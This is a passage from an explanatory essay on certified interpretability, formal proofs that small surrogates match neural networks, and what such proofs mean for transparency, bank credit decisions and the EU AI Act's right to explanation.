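A proof can also cover a model's whole input space if someone knows how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small Transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers found from the weights that the models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number they attend to most.

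They used this knowledge to write 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof, each of which establishes a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Three of them show the trade-off.

| Method of proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also simplify the model using the full interpretation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

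The second method works because if one of these one-layer models is right about certain related inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the original input with four. The third method replaces parts of the model with simpler approximations. Each leaves a small remainder that the researchers could not explain, and a proof has to cover the case where the remainders combine in the worst possible way. Some proofs that used cruder approximations guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, although the models were almost always right.

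These results amount to certificates for a surrogate, the rule "name the largest number". The rule always gives the correct answer, so its precision equals the model's accuracy, and its coverage is 100%. The table also shows that a certificate need not reflect any understanding, since running the model on every input requires none and gives the best guarantee. A proof that is both short and strong does suggest understanding. Gross and colleagues found that interpretations closer to the model's real workings gave stronger guarantees for the same length of proof.

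Later work has used this to grade explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared rival accounts of networks that learn to combine rearrangements of a few objects, and preferred its own because it led to shorter proofs of stronger guarantees. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a type of layer that earlier researchers had left unexplained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for judging how accurate and simple an explanation is. All these networks perform small mathematical tasks, and Gross and colleagues doubt that the errors in larger networks will always have a short explanation.

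### The largest models so far

In 2026, several researchers obtained guarantees about much larger models by narrowing what they guarantee. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits in image classifiers that stay close to the full network throughout a continuous region Z:

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where f_C is the circuit, f_G is the full network and δ is the tolerance. They join the two into one larger network with a shared input and have a verifier bound the difference between their outputs. They report that tiny changes to an image are enough to break the agreement of circuits that researchers select by sampling.

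Somani verified a circuit in a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2, but had to rebuild part of the model first. He removed a type of layer that makes proofs difficult and replaced some of the attention mechanism with a short program. For each of 1,280 listed prompts, he then proved that the circuit chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and that small disturbances to its final internal state don't change the choice. The proofs took 67 seconds. They apply only to the rebuilt model and the listed prompts, and a solver found a counterexample outside the list.

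In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a component of the original GPT-2 called an attention head keeps attending most to the same word when the numbers that represent the words change slightly. They compared two heads to which earlier researchers had given the same role. For a very small change, the method proved that one head kept its target in all 60 test sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. For the version with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per example. The results for deeper layers rest partly on error estimates from samples, with a safety margin.

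The regions in that study mostly allow changes of no more than 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the region around a sentence contains no other sentence that a user could type. Such a certificate therefore doesn't directly help a person predict the model's response to new text.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied replacement networks, which imitate one layer of a language model with features that people can label. For each layer, they proved an upper limit on the difference between the replacement and the original over a set of internal states built from paraphrases of a sentence. They applied this method to models as large as the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. In GPT-2, the difference grew in later layers, and they think it became too large for meaningful interpretation. Retraining one replacement network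 with the proof in mind cut the limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a paraphrase, perhaps because GPT-2 itself is unstable. When the researchers replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases.

Ladner and Althoff can't yet combine the guarantees for separate layers into one guarantee for the whole model. Their replacement networks would also be too large for a person to run. So although certificates now scale to models with a billion parameters, nobody has proved that a surrogate a person can use matches the outputs of such a model over a broad range of text.

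### The same function and the same computation

If engineers overcame all these limits and proved that a small surrogate matches an opaque network on every possible input, coverage and precision would both be perfect. The network would then have borrowed simulatability everywhere, because a person could predict any of its outputs by running the surrogate. But the network and the surrogate could still compute the same function in different ways.

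Hadad and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six nodes compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and x₂⊕x₂, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1". The network combines all six nodes with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. The first node alone computes the same function, and so do the second and fourth together, because x₁⊕(x₁⊕x₂) is x₂. These two circuits share no nodes, but both match the network on every input, so perfect agreement can't show which of them, if either, describes how the network gets its answer. If engineers added a billion more pairs of nodes that cancel, the rule "output x₂" would still predict every output, but no person could work through the network.

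Somani found a similar ambiguity in a real network. Before he rebuilt any attention heads, he switched off the two that his search had selected for quotation marks. The full model still chose correctly for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so although the later proof about one circuit is correct, the model has another way to do the task.

Whether this matters depends on what transparency is for. Lipton requires a person to follow the model's own calculations. For someone who only wants to predict what a model will do, a proven surrogate is enough within the proven domain, and a person may make fewer mistakes with a short surrogate than with the model's own steps. For Gross and colleagues' Transformers, the surrogate is to name the largest of four numbers, which anyone can do in a second. Working through the model would take roughly 12,500 multiplications, or about three and a half hours at one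 a second.

But the surrogate doesn't describe the network's computation, so it doesn't show which part of the network to change to correct a fault, or what a retrained version will do. Calling the network transparent would hide the fact that the bank would need a new proof for a new version, while the officer with the three-question tree can read a new tree in a minute.

The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* raises a different objection to Lipton's test. It argues that if a person must be able to run a model in reasonable time, no model that outperforms people can pass. This isn't quite right, since a person can do better by following a good procedure than by using their own judgement. Arora and colleagues' logistic regression recognised fake hotel reviews far more often than people do, and someone with a list of its weights could add them up for one review. The post proposes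 a more useful test, which counts an algorithm as simulatable if a person could study it for a few hours and then carry it out with pen and blank paper, however long that takes. A program that plays a game by searching through many moves could pass, because its procedure is short, even if slow to run. A network with millions of unexplained weights would fail, because nobody could remember them.

This version relaxes the time limit but still requires the person to carry out the model's own procedure. Under either version, a surrogate's score can't establish that a person can do so. The direct evidence is the model itself, a count of the most steps any input can require, and a test in which people run the model. The first bank's tree requires at most three questions. The test with people is still necessary, since nearly a quarter of Slack and colleagues' participants made a mistake with a flow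 chart in front of them.

### Would a perfect explanation replace the model?

Rudin argues that if an explanation were completely faithful to a model, nobody would need the model. Suppose engineers prove that the first bank's tree makes the same decision as the second bank's network for every possible applicant. The second bank could then switch the network off and use the tree, and the officer could follow the computation that actually makes the decision. In this case Rudin is right. The network may have been necessary to find the tree, but it has no further use, so the proof is a reason to replace the network rather than to call it transparent.

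The argument depends on the surrogate matching everything that people use the model for. If the bank also sets interest rates from the network's estimates of risk, a tree that reproduces only approvals and refusals can't replace the network. Somani's circuit only chooses between two quotation marks, which is a small part of what the language model around it predicts. Most certified surrogates likewise match the model perfectly on only one narrow task or region.

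A bank could still replace part of its model. If engineers proved that the network refuses everyone with a score below 500, the bank could apply that rule directly and send only the other applicants to the network. For applicants below 500, the officer would follow the steps that produce the decision. Decisions about the other applicants would still come from the network, which would be as opaque as before.

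Secrecy can also make a model opaque, and proofs don't address it. SPE's *Stop Explaining Black Box Models and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, a summary of Rudin's paper, notes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. A bank can simulate its own secret three-question decision tree, but an applicant can't. The bank may have commercial reasons to keep the tree secret, even if outsiders discover a perfect copy.

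### What regulators could rely on

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness, contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation that uses the system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require a model that a person can work through, or an explanation that predicts other decisions. Günther and colleagues doubt that today's local explanations would satisfy the article, because many of them rule out so little about a complex model.

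It also matters who supplies the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish two situations in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Engineers who debug their own model, or a company that develops a diagnostic tool with doctors, want the most revealing explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan doesn't, because the applicant might use the explanation to challenge the decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that local explanations are ambiguous enough for the bank to choose a convenient one without anyone noticing. They wrote about a draft of the Act with no general duty to explain, but their argument applies just as well to a legal right to an explanation.

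Proofs would solve only part of this problem, because an explanation that has been proved true can still be selective. Suppose the network refuses everyone with a score of 649 or lower and also everyone from a certain district. Both rules hold without exception, and both apply to an applicant from that district with a score of 610. The bank can give this applicant the score rule, with a proof attached, and never mention the district rule.

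Bordt and colleagues also argue that an outside examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that it is usually better to test the decisions directly. This goes too far for rules that come with a stated region, because an examiner who can query the network could draw 300 suitable applicants from the region and would probably expose a rule that is wrong 5% of the time. But testing decisions directly is the right advice for the applicant from the excluded district. An examiner who submits the same application with a different address, and a score above 649, will find the second rule whatever the bank chose to explain.

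Formal methods could help in the same way if the regulator chose the question. It could demand a proof that changing the address never changes the decision, instead of accepting a proof that a low score is sufficient for refusal. De Palma and colleagues' method looks for features that provably don't matter near a given input. A guarantee for every applicant would be harder to obtain, and no current method could provide one for the largest models.

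Where society isn't willing to leave the bank this much discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to forbid the opaque model and favour one that is interpretable or otherwise constrained. If the bank had to publish a three-question tree, anyone could see if one of the questions was about districts. The regulator would still need to check that the bank uses the tree it published. A computer can run the tree in a fraction of a second, so the regulator could put every application from the past year through it and compare the results with the bank's decisions.
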